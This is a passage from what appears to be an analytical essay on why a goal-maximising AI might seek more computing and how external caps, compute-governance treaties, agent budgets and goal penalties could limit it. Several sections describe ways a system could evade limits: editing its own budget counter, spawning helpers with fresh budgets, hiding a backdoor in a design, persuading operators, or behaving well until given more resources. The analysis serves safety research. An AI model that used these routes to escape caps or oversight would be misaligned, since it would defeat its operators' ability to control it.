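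The sampling curve is the only one of these that gives a maximiser a lasting reason to want huge computers. A laptop can run the primality test as many times as is worthwhile, and more computation doesn't help with the stained lens.

### What repetition leaves behind

The same kind of floor lies under very small calculated risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption that the argument A behind it is sound. The full probability is

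P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. With the same two numbers, the robot's chance of failure rises from 10⁻¹³ to about one in a million, and an eleventh check changes that total by less than a ten-millionth of its value.

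Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in calculating an ordinary probability could just as well mean the true risk is lower, but when the calculated figure is close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. They also think one in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a slip in a simple calculation, partly because hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Computers do arithmetic far more reliably than nurses, but several of the paper's examples of errors involve computers. A flaw in Intel's Pentium chip affected three to five million processors in 1993, and a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

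Repeating a calculation does not necessarily expose a hardware fault either. In *silent data corruption*, a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes an investigation at Facebook that found hundreds of processors with this problem. Unlike the random bit flips that radiation causes, such faults can be repeatable, so the same chip may give the same wrong answer twice. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that defective chips slip through testing into data centres at least ten times as often as published industry targets allow. Adding machines also adds faults. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) puts the average time between failures at a few hours for supercomputers like Frontier, which has about 8.7 million cores. A robot that seized a data centre to become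 more certain about its cauldron would also have to manage the data centre's errors, for instance by running each calculation on chips of different makes.

The robot's sensors also limit how much more computation can help. Processing a recording cannot add information about the cauldron that the recording lacks, a basic result of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Analysis can extract the information that is there, which may include signs of the stain on the lens. After that, the robot needs a new observation, which it could get by putting a scale under the cauldron or asking somebody to look.

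The robot may also have misunderstood the goal. If the person wanted the cauldron in the next room filled, the robot's cameras and scales can show that this cauldron is full, but not that it is the wrong one. Asking the person a short question would remove more doubt than any amount of further computing.

So for computation alone, premise 3 often fails or holds only by a negligible margin. It is harder to reject for resources in general, because physical resources such as scales, spare parts and guards may each remove some doubt that calculation could not. More computation can still help indirectly, since a robot that thinks longer may identify a fault it had overlooked or design a better sensor.

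### Language models with larger budgets

Researchers can measure return curves directly with large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time. They vary the inference computation, the computing a trained model uses while working on a problem, and record how often the model succeeds.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early large study of repeated attempts, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave a model up to 250 tries at each of a set of real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one try and 56% at least once in 250 tries, while the best single-try system fixed 43%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the general pattern as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the negative logarithm of the average success rate by the same factor. For any one problem with success rate s, the chance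 of failing k independent tries is (1 − s)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, as in the primality test. The average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly because the hardest problems, with tiny values of s, soon account for most of the remaining failures.

These gains are measured by counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so they are useful only when something can identify the correct attempt. Automatic tests do this for software, but a robot that produces ten thousand conflicting answers about its cauldron has no such test to pick out the right one.

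The most detailed recent measurements are in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 30 million tokens per run. They ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told after every answer whether it was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and software summarised its earlier work when it became too long for the model to process.

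| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
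| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro is not surprising, since the budget less than doubled. Performance on HealthBench did plateau, at least under this set-up, because 625 times the usual budget produced almost no improvement. The results behind the two large averages vary widely between models, by about ten points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems.

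More tokens also helped less when the model had to judge its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. Even the 9.3-point gain relied on lenient scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

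Most runs without feedback ended long before the model used up its token budget. The software stopped a run once the model had given three or more equivalent answers in a row, and at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench. A maximiser in the same position would look for a different approach or different evidence.

The budget at which extra computation stops helping changes as models improve. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and concluded that extra computation cannot help a model solve a problem beyond its basic abilities, but those abilities change. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models the AISI team tested levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones, and on TerminalBench all six were still improving at the largest budget. In AISI's simulated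 network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An operator therefore can't assume that because today's model stops improving beyond a certain budget, its successor will too.

### Longer reasoning, worse answers

Unlike the ideal maximiser of Good's theorem, language models do not reliably ignore their own bad reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probability puzzles inserted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When no reasoning length was set and the question contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from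 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

The problem is not general. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke this decline, and they found none on standard arithmetic tests. Another of their experiments shows that evidence can correct the problem. They asked models to predict students' grades from facts about the students' lives. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. When the researchers gave it a few examples of real students and their grades, it largely stayed with hours of study.

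Other work finds that more reasoning helps only up to a point. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) finds the same pattern when researchers prompt mid-sized models to keep thinking. It gets better results by dividing the tokens among several separate lines of reasoning and taking a majority vote.

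Voting over repeated samples works only if the wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, so voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with it off. Reasoning therefore removes many errors, but those that remain are harder to detect by repeated sampling.

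In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) find that a vote among samples from one model settles within a few dozen draws. After that, more samples can only increase confidence in a mistake. A system that treats agreement among its samples as independent evidence will therefore estimate a tiny residual risk while the true risk is unchanged. It may then stop too early, whereas a system that accounts for this problem has a reason to look for evidence beyond its own samples.

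Using different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models from the same company tend to share more errors, as do more accurate models, so a second model's opinion may become less useful as models improve. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a more favorable view of consensus among independently trained models, but also treats the independence of their errors as decisive.

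*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) tests language models on a problem that reasoning cannot solve. The models have to reconcile invented business records, such as the dispatch state of a warehouse, whose true values the experimenters chose at random. No model can work out a random choice from its training, so the experiment includes steps that read the authoritative source and write its value directly into the record. These steps are equivalent to checking the cauldron by putting a hand in the water.

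### How much computing physics allows

The laws of physics would eventually stop a system from gaining more computing power. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Operations that erase nothing can in principle avoid this minimum, so it does not set a firm limit on computing. Hans Bremermann proposed a speed limit, usually given as about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of computer, though critics have disputed his derivation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd uses a later theorem about how fast a quantum system with a given energy can change state. He concludes that one kilogram of matter, with all its mass converted to usable energy, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

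An exascale supercomputer such as Frontier performs about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 5 × 10³² times as fast, or 5 × 10²⁸ times if each arithmetic operation counts as ten thousand of Lloyd's simpler ones. The physical limit on a computer's size is no tighter. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) gives roughly 9,760 kilometres, about 1.5 times the Earth's radius, as the radius at which a solid diamond computer would collapse under its own gravity.

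## Limits imposed on the machine from outside

The simplest external caps apply to a single computer that only answers questions, which *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls an Oracle AI. Restricting a machine to answers doesn't by itself remove its reason to acquire resources, since the engineers in the Riemann story asked only for an answer. *Thinking Inside the Box* discusses two further rules, a time limit and a reset.

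Under a time limit, the system gives the best answer it can find within a fixed period and then shuts down. If it has until noon, it gains nothing from a plan to spend ten years building supercomputers. But it may be able to do a lot before noon by using many machines at once, and a copy of the program on another computer keeps running after the original shuts down. The time limit therefore works only on a computer that has no way to reach other computers.

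Resetting the system to its original state after every answer prevents an unfinished task from giving it a motive in later ones. Suppose it fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the time allowed, and the next day somebody asks it to design a data centre. If it still has a reason to finish the proof, it could hide a backdoor in the design and later use the data centre to continue the proof. After a reset, it has no unfinished proof. However, operators can still carry information past the reset by copying it from one answer into the next question. A system that always starts afresh also can't build on its own results, so its users will be tempted to let it remember.

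The paper's overall verdict is cautious. An Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted system, but it remains potentially dangerous.

### Memory and processing near human levels

A time limit doesn't restrict how much the machine can do within that time. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting the machine's power. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to human ability at that task. They aim for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad competence of a person, that is no more capable than an average human.

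One way to choose the limits is to give the machine no more capacity than the human brain. The brain has about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, so at one bit each it stores less than 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider this far too generous, because a machine might store knowledge much more compactly. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits, about 125 megabytes, to pass for human in conversation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose a limit of 10 gigabytes, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12 gigabytes and a machine with constant access to all of it would be superhuman in that respect. For working memory they suggest two or three pointers to items in the long-term store, since people can hold only about seven items in mind. They would also slow the machine's decisions, for instance by making it take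 longer when it has more options to weigh.

A limit on processing speed is harder to set. Bostrom put the brain's capacity at no more than about 10¹⁷ operations per second, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy doubt that this is the right bound. Evolution fitted the brain for particular tasks and did not necessarily make it efficient, so a better-organised machine could outperform a person with fewer operations. Limiting the machine to the brain's roughly ten cycles per second wouldn't work either, because the brain does far more in parallel than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, eight times the proposed ceiling on storage, but performs only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure for the brain.

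Trazzi and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that limited hardware does not really restrict a system that can buy computing power online or change its own structure. They suggest encrypting its source code to make changes harder, and argue that a system with only human-level intelligence could not persuade people to lift its limits. That is hard to accept, because people persuade each other every day, and anyone with a payment card can rent a server. They list other weaknesses of the proposal, including the possibility that no system so heavily constrained could be generally intelligent.

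### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that would have no use for outside computers even if it could get them.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI works in episodes with a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward in the current episode.

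To seize a data centre, BoMAI would have to influence the world outside the room, which it can do only through an operator who leaves. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so the data centre cannot raise the score it is maximising. Premise 3, that more resources always raise the probability of success at least a little, is therefore false for resources outside the room. The design needs both the room and the short horizon. An agent that cared about later episodes could persuade the operator to do something useful for it after leaving, and an agent without the room might get outside help before the episode ended.

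However, BoMAI, like the reward-learning agent described earlier, cannot tell from its observations exactly what its reward is. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number in the computer's memory. An agent that believed it was the number in memory might trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator started a process that eventually changed the memory's contents.

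Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's remedy is a computation limit on the agent's own theories of the world. Each theory may use ℓ cells of memory to predict what happens during an episode, and its initial weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a theory that needs 20 more cells than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, other things being equal. A theory that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that treats the world as frozen until the door opens. A strong enough penalty should therefore lead the agent to discard it.

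Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers, which requires so many theories that nobody could run the algorithm in practice. It also assumes that every sufficiently accurate but dangerous theory needs more memory than the true one. Their only support for this is loose evidence that successful game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments. The proof further assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument from the set-up requires a room that keeps information in. The theorem gives no limit on how long BoMAI takes to settle on harmless theories, so it does not rule out a dangerous theory in the early episodes.

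Even a BoMAI that satisfied all these assumptions would have a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover the errors and try again.

### Budgets for working agents

An agent that repairs software or books travel needs access to outside systems, so operators limit the resources it may use instead of isolating it. Such an agent usually consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results to it. The program can count tokens, steps, minutes or money, and stop calling the model when the total reaches a limit. This cap doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, provided the agent can't edit the program. An agent with permission to change files on its own machine may be able to do this, so a careful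 operator keeps the counter on another machine.

How well a budget works depends heavily on what it covers. A limit on tokens doesn't count the work of programs that the model writes, and a few hundred tokens of code can keep a processor busy for a week. If an agent can start ten helpers and each receives a fresh budget, the agent effectively has eleven budgets. Operating systems such as Linux can address this by capping the total memory and processor time used by a program and everything it starts. Spending limits can act late because charges may take hours to appear on a cloud account, so a prepaid balance that can't go below zero is a firmer cap.

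Operators usually set these limits to control costs and to stop agents that are stuck in a loop. A budget that is sensible for controlling costs can still be far too large to prevent an agent from acquiring resources, since renting a server or copying a password takes very little computation. A later section describes what agents have done on reaching their limits.

### Metered chips and global ceilings

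An operator's budget limits only that operator's agents, but several writers have proposed limits that would apply to everyone. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and processing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for standard accounting of the computation used to train and run AI models, with hard caps on both. The caps are meant to stop AI systems from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. The law would impose them, and security features built into AI chips would help enforce them.

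*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. It would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

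These numbers are far from settled. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The four are Aguirre's, MIRI's, *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs beyond a critical size.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
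|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | – | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues deliberately set theirs below the computation used to train some models that already existed in 2025, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. The limits on speed and total computation also work together. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to make a prohibited run practical.

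The proposals include chips that enforce such limits themselves, by refusing to work without a valid licence, restricting how fast they exchange data with other chips, or shutting down on a remote command. Much of this technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. Their draft therefore relies at first on inspectors with physical access to the chips.

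A ceiling on training is meant to keep people from building a dangerous system, but it does not directly stop an existing system from gathering computers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether thresholds should also count computation used after initial training, including to run a model. MIRI's draft leaves the running of existing models largely unrestricted. MIRI accepts that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control that too, by more invasive means. Aguirre's cap on speed does apply to running systems, but 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s, so a cauldron-filling robot could seize a large data centre without exceeding the cap.

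MIRI's draft treaty would hinder a running system most by tracking chips. Every party would keep a register of its larger clusters and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer. A system trying to assemble a few hundred chips would have to get past these checks or find untracked chips.

Untracked chips would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, mainly on the basis of one study of satellite images, that a facility with 10,000 H100s is usually detectable because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. At full speed, the chips in that container would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under four months. A ban at that level therefore has to rely on tracking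 chips from the factory rather than on satellites. Tracking is feasible for new chips because very few companies can make them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million existing AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner.

### What a system has and what it wants

Apart from BoMAI's short horizon, all these measures limit what a system has without changing which outcomes its utility function scores highly. This is the central objection to external caps. If the system would score higher with more computers, the cap is another obstacle to a better score.

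How much this matters depends on the goal. With its cap of 20 computer-hours, the cauldron robot can reach a 0.97 probability of success, compared with 0.98 if it takes over a data centre. If a failed attempt to break out would lead the operators to empty the cauldron, the same calculation as for retaliating owners shows that the robot will accept about a 1% risk of failure. Tightening the cap makes breaking out harder but also more attractive. With a cap of one hour, the robot can reach only 0.95 and will accept about a 3% risk.

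Suppose a machine has the open-ended goal of calculating digits of pi, and its score is the number of computer-hours it can spend on the task. It scores 20 within the cap and 10,000 with the data centre. The cauldron robot would usually stay within the cap, but this machine will try to break out whenever its chance of success is better than 1 in 500, even if failure would leave it with a score of zero.

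A cap is still useful against such a machine, because the machine has to plan its escape with the computing power it has. In AISI's simulated network attack, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a budget of 10 million would have stopped all of them, regardless of their goals. A cap also gives people time to notice what a system is doing, and limits the damage it can do before they stop it. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if AI chips are concentrated in known places, other governments can watch them more easily and disable them before a violating country finishes building a superintelligence.

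The extra time a computing cap provides helps only if someone is monitoring the system. A system that expects a larger computing budget next month also has a reason to behave well until it gets one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore record how much computing power each task takes, in logs the system can't erase, so that supervisors could spot unexplained work. If the system escapes, the cap no longer limits the damage.

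### Efficiency gains and fixed numbers

The other main objection is that any fixed number becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall after t years to

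10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

After a little over four years, this falls to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

One response is to keep lowering the limit, and MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body lower it immediately for thirty days in an emergency. Each reduction brings more people and smaller sites under the rules. As dangerous systems come to need less computation, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before the monitoring of known chips does. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

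Their solution is to slow the improvement of AI algorithms by banning some of the research on them. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only techniques on an official list. They think the ban is enforceable because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, but they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The need for such a ban also shows that a ceiling on computation can do little by itself over the long run.

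Budgets for individual agents weaken in the same way. A limit of 10 million tokens that prevents today's models from completing a network attack may not stop their successors, so operators need to retest the limit with each new model. More efficient software does, however, reduce the incentive to escape when the goal is finite. If better software lets the cauldron robot reach 0.98 within its 20 hours, the most it could gain by breaking out falls from 0.03 to 0.02. The pi machine's incentive doesn't shrink, because software that doubles its output doubles its score both inside and outside the cap. It will still try to escape whenever its chance of success is better than 1 in 500.

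## Limits written into the goal

If a limit is part of the system's goal, the system doesn't gain by breaking it, whereas it might gain by breaking an external cap. The limit can be a *constraint*, R ≤ B, where R is the amount of a resource the system uses and B is its budget. Or it can be a *penalty*, which subtracts λR from the task score, where λ is the penalty per unit of the resource.

### A price on checking

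Suppose each of the robot's checks on the full cauldron now carries a penalty of 0.000001. As before, the residual risk starts at 0.001 and each check removes 90% of what remains. The third check gains 0.000009, well above the penalty. The fourth would gain only 0.0000009, slightly less than the penalty, so the robot stops after three, leaving a one-in-a-million risk.

The harm from a badly chosen computation penalty λ depends on how quickly the returns to further computation diminish. In this example, each tenfold cut in λ adds just one check. But if the robot could reduce its risk only by random sampling, and the risk after n samples were 0.001/√n, the best number of samples would be (0.0005/λ)^(2/3), which grows a hundredfold each time λ falls a thousandfold.

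| Price per check or sample | Checks, if each removes 90% of the risk | Samples, if the risk is 0.001/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 63 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6 | 6,300 |
| 10⁻¹² | 9 | 630,000 |

Increasing the reward for a task has the same effect as reducing the penalty for each check. If a full cauldron scores 1,000 instead of 1, perhaps because a hospital needs the water, every gain is a thousand times larger, and the robot makes six checks under the original penalty. A designer who reuses a minor task's penalty for an important task therefore in effect reduces it.

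With an open-ended goal, a constant penalty per computer-hour may not produce moderate behaviour, whatever its size. The machine that calculates digits of pi scores 1 for every computer-hour, so it takes every computer it can get if the penalty is less than 1 and does nothing if the penalty is more than 1. A penalty per hour that rises with use works better. If the machine's score is R − 0.025R², where R is the number of computer-hours it uses, it scores highest by using exactly 20 hours.

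A budget of three checks and a penalty of 0.000001 per check lead to the same behaviour unless the designer has misjudged something. Given a budget of 20 checks, a maximiser makes all 20, although the last 17 together gain less than a millionth, because nothing in the goal rewards it for leaving checks unused. With the penalty, it stops at three. But if the stake is much larger than the designer expected, the penalty allows resource use to grow, while the budget still caps it.

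### Certainty about the budget

A budget also gives the robot something new to be unsure about. Suppose it scores 1 if the cauldron is full *and* it has used no more than 20 computer-hours, and 0 otherwise. Its meter reads 12 hours, but a forgotten job may be running on a processor that the meter doesn't cover. By Cromwell's rule, the robot can't be certain that it is within budget, just as it can't be certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the risk of an overrun at 0.001, and each audit catches nine tenths of the remaining stray jobs in time to stop them, then every further audit brings a smaller gain but never zero, as with checking the cauldron.

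Whether the robot then spends without end depends on what the budget covers. If every audit uses some of the same 20 hours, the robot has to stop auditing before they run out. If the budget covers only processor time, and the robot can also audit with cameras, guards or hired accountants, it can always use more of them. Arbital describes a similar problem with an agent whose goal includes keeping its side effects low. The agent would try as hard as it could to push them towards zero, and might go to strange extremes.

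Requiring certainty makes things worse. No plan, not even doing nothing, has probability 1 of staying within budget, so no plan qualifies and the goal gives the robot no guidance. The designer can instead require a probability of, say, 0.99, and the robot can stop auditing when it reaches that level. But this condition ignores the size of an overrun. A plan that uses 10 hours 99 times in 100, and 10,000 hours otherwise, passes just like one that always uses 10. With a penalty of 0.001 per hour, the average penalty is 0.11 for the risky plan and 0.01 for the steady one.

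A per-hour penalty lowers the robot's score according to the resources it expects to use, and an audit cannot recover hours already used. An audit is worthwhile only if it is likely to find a running job that would use more resources than the audit itself. The penalty also gives the robot a reason to limit further use after it has used too much. Under a strict budget, a robot that discovers at hour 21 that it has exceeded the limit scores 0 whatever it does next, so it has no reason to avoid using another 10,000 hours. With the penalty, each of those hours would still lower its score by 0.001.

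Strict constraints can also forbid things that the user wants. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, compares an agent that could save a few seconds by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes protects the vase but makes the omelette impossible, however much the user wants it. A penalty of the right size outweighs the few seconds saved but not the value of the omelette. When such a penalty is used to limit resources, however, a large enough reward can justify any amount of use.

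A designer can prevent that by ranking the limit above the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores, for deference, keeping its off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The agent combines them lexicographically, so a lower-ranked score counts only when all the higher-ranked scores are tied. No reward for the task can then outweigh a breach of a higher-ranked limit. But a strict ranking brings back the endless auditing if the agent can always raise a higher-ranked score slightly by using more resources.

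### The system, the box and the clock

A constraint on R and a penalty on R both depend on how the designer measures it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom ran into this difficulty in their paper on Oracle AI. To write a goal that requires a system to stay in its box, the designer has to define the system, the box and, if there is a deadline, the clock.

Any of the three definitions can let resource use escape the limit. If "the system" means one running program, the definition leaves out copies, scripts and any successor that the program trains. If it means one machine, the definition leaves out the same program running on another machine. A power cable runs through the walls of even a solid box, and electronic components emit radio signals that could affect nearby devices. The machine may be able to reset an internal clock, and somebody could tamper with the connection to an external one.

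The list of resources is just as hard to complete. Rented and stolen machines are obvious entries, but a limit on memory also has to include notes on paper, or the system can print its intermediate results and read them back later. The goal also has to weigh human labour against computing. If it penalizes an hour of computing but not an hour of a clerk's time, the plan with the lowest penalty may be to hire a thousand clerks. If it penalizes human time too heavily, the robot won't ask the short question that would show it had filled the wrong cauldron.

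Instead of listing resources, a designer could define R as the amount of computing done anywhere in the world, minus the amount that would have been done if the system had never run. This includes clerks' laptops and stolen servers without naming them. It also includes things nobody wants to discourage, such as extra work that people do on their computers because the system fixed a fault. R can also be negative. At 0.001 per hour, a robot that shuts down somebody else's 10,000-hour job earns 10 points, ten times the value of a full cauldron. Counting only increases, or penalizing changes in both directions, removes that reward.

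Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also had doubts about a steep discount rate, which would make the system care so little about later rewards that it would not start long projects. If a reward loses half its value every minute, a reward an hour away keeps less than a billionth of a billionth of its value, so a ten-year plan to build supercomputers is almost worthless. But the system would also care almost as little about anything that goes wrong an hour from now, such as a flooded cellar or a program it has left running on other people's machines. Like milder forms of impatience, a steep discount rate also favors whatever brings in more computers immediately, and its effect depends on how the clock is defined.

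### Delegation to a helper

Successors and helpers need separate treatment because they can defeat an otherwise well-designed limit. Suppose R counts only the hours the robot's own program runs, with a penalty of 0.001 per hour. If the robot took over the data centre itself, it would use 10,000 hours and score −9.02. Instead, it spends 2 hours writing a helper that takes over the data centre. The probability that the cauldron is full is 0.98 either way, so the robot scores 0.98 − 0.002 = 0.978. If the robot analysed the camera footage itself, it would score only 0.960.

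The robot hasn't broken any rule, and a higher price does little to deter it. At ten times the price, delegation scores 0.960, analysing the footage 0.870 and a quick look 0.940. The quick look, which takes one hour, beats delegation only when the price is above 0.03 per hour. If the robot could also write the helper in one hour, delegation would score higher at any price. A strict budget of 20 hours doesn't prevent delegation either, because the robot uses only 2 of them.

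Copying the robot's goal into the helper is not enough. If "this program" in the copied goal refers to the helper, then the helper has the same reason as the robot to write an unlimited helper of its own. If the phrase still refers to the robot, the goal does not count the helper's hours.

The natural remedy is to penalise the robot for everything its helpers use, and everything their helpers use. With that rule, the data-centre plan scores about −9.02 again. The penalty has to apply when the robot decides whether to build a helper, so it depends on predicting what the helper will do. If the robot underestimates how much its helpers will use, it will build too many of them.

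The rule also needs a definition of a helper. Arbital points out that building even a thermostat forces part of the environment towards a particular temperature. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong compares a helper with a rolling boulder. Programming determines the helper's path just as momentum determines the boulder's, and he finds it hard to define a difference that would make an agent responsible for one and not the other. A commenter asks who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. People consider Carl's age and many other details when answering such questions, and the commenter concludes that a robust measure may need to include similar details about the world. A reply calls responsibility "a red herring" and argues that a simple measure can work.

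A single computation budget for the robot and all its helpers, like an operating system's cap on a program and everything it starts, avoids some of this difficulty. But it covers only helpers on computers where someone tracks their computation. It doesn't cover helpers that the robot sends elsewhere or persuades a person to write, so for those the designer has to rely on external caps or on some broader measure of what the robot has done.

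### Penalties for changing the world

A broader measure would penalize the robot for its effects on the world, including those it causes through helpers. Researchers call this approach *low impact*. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the aim as getting an AI to do its task and nothing else, but admit that a formal definition is elusive.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the score

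u − μI

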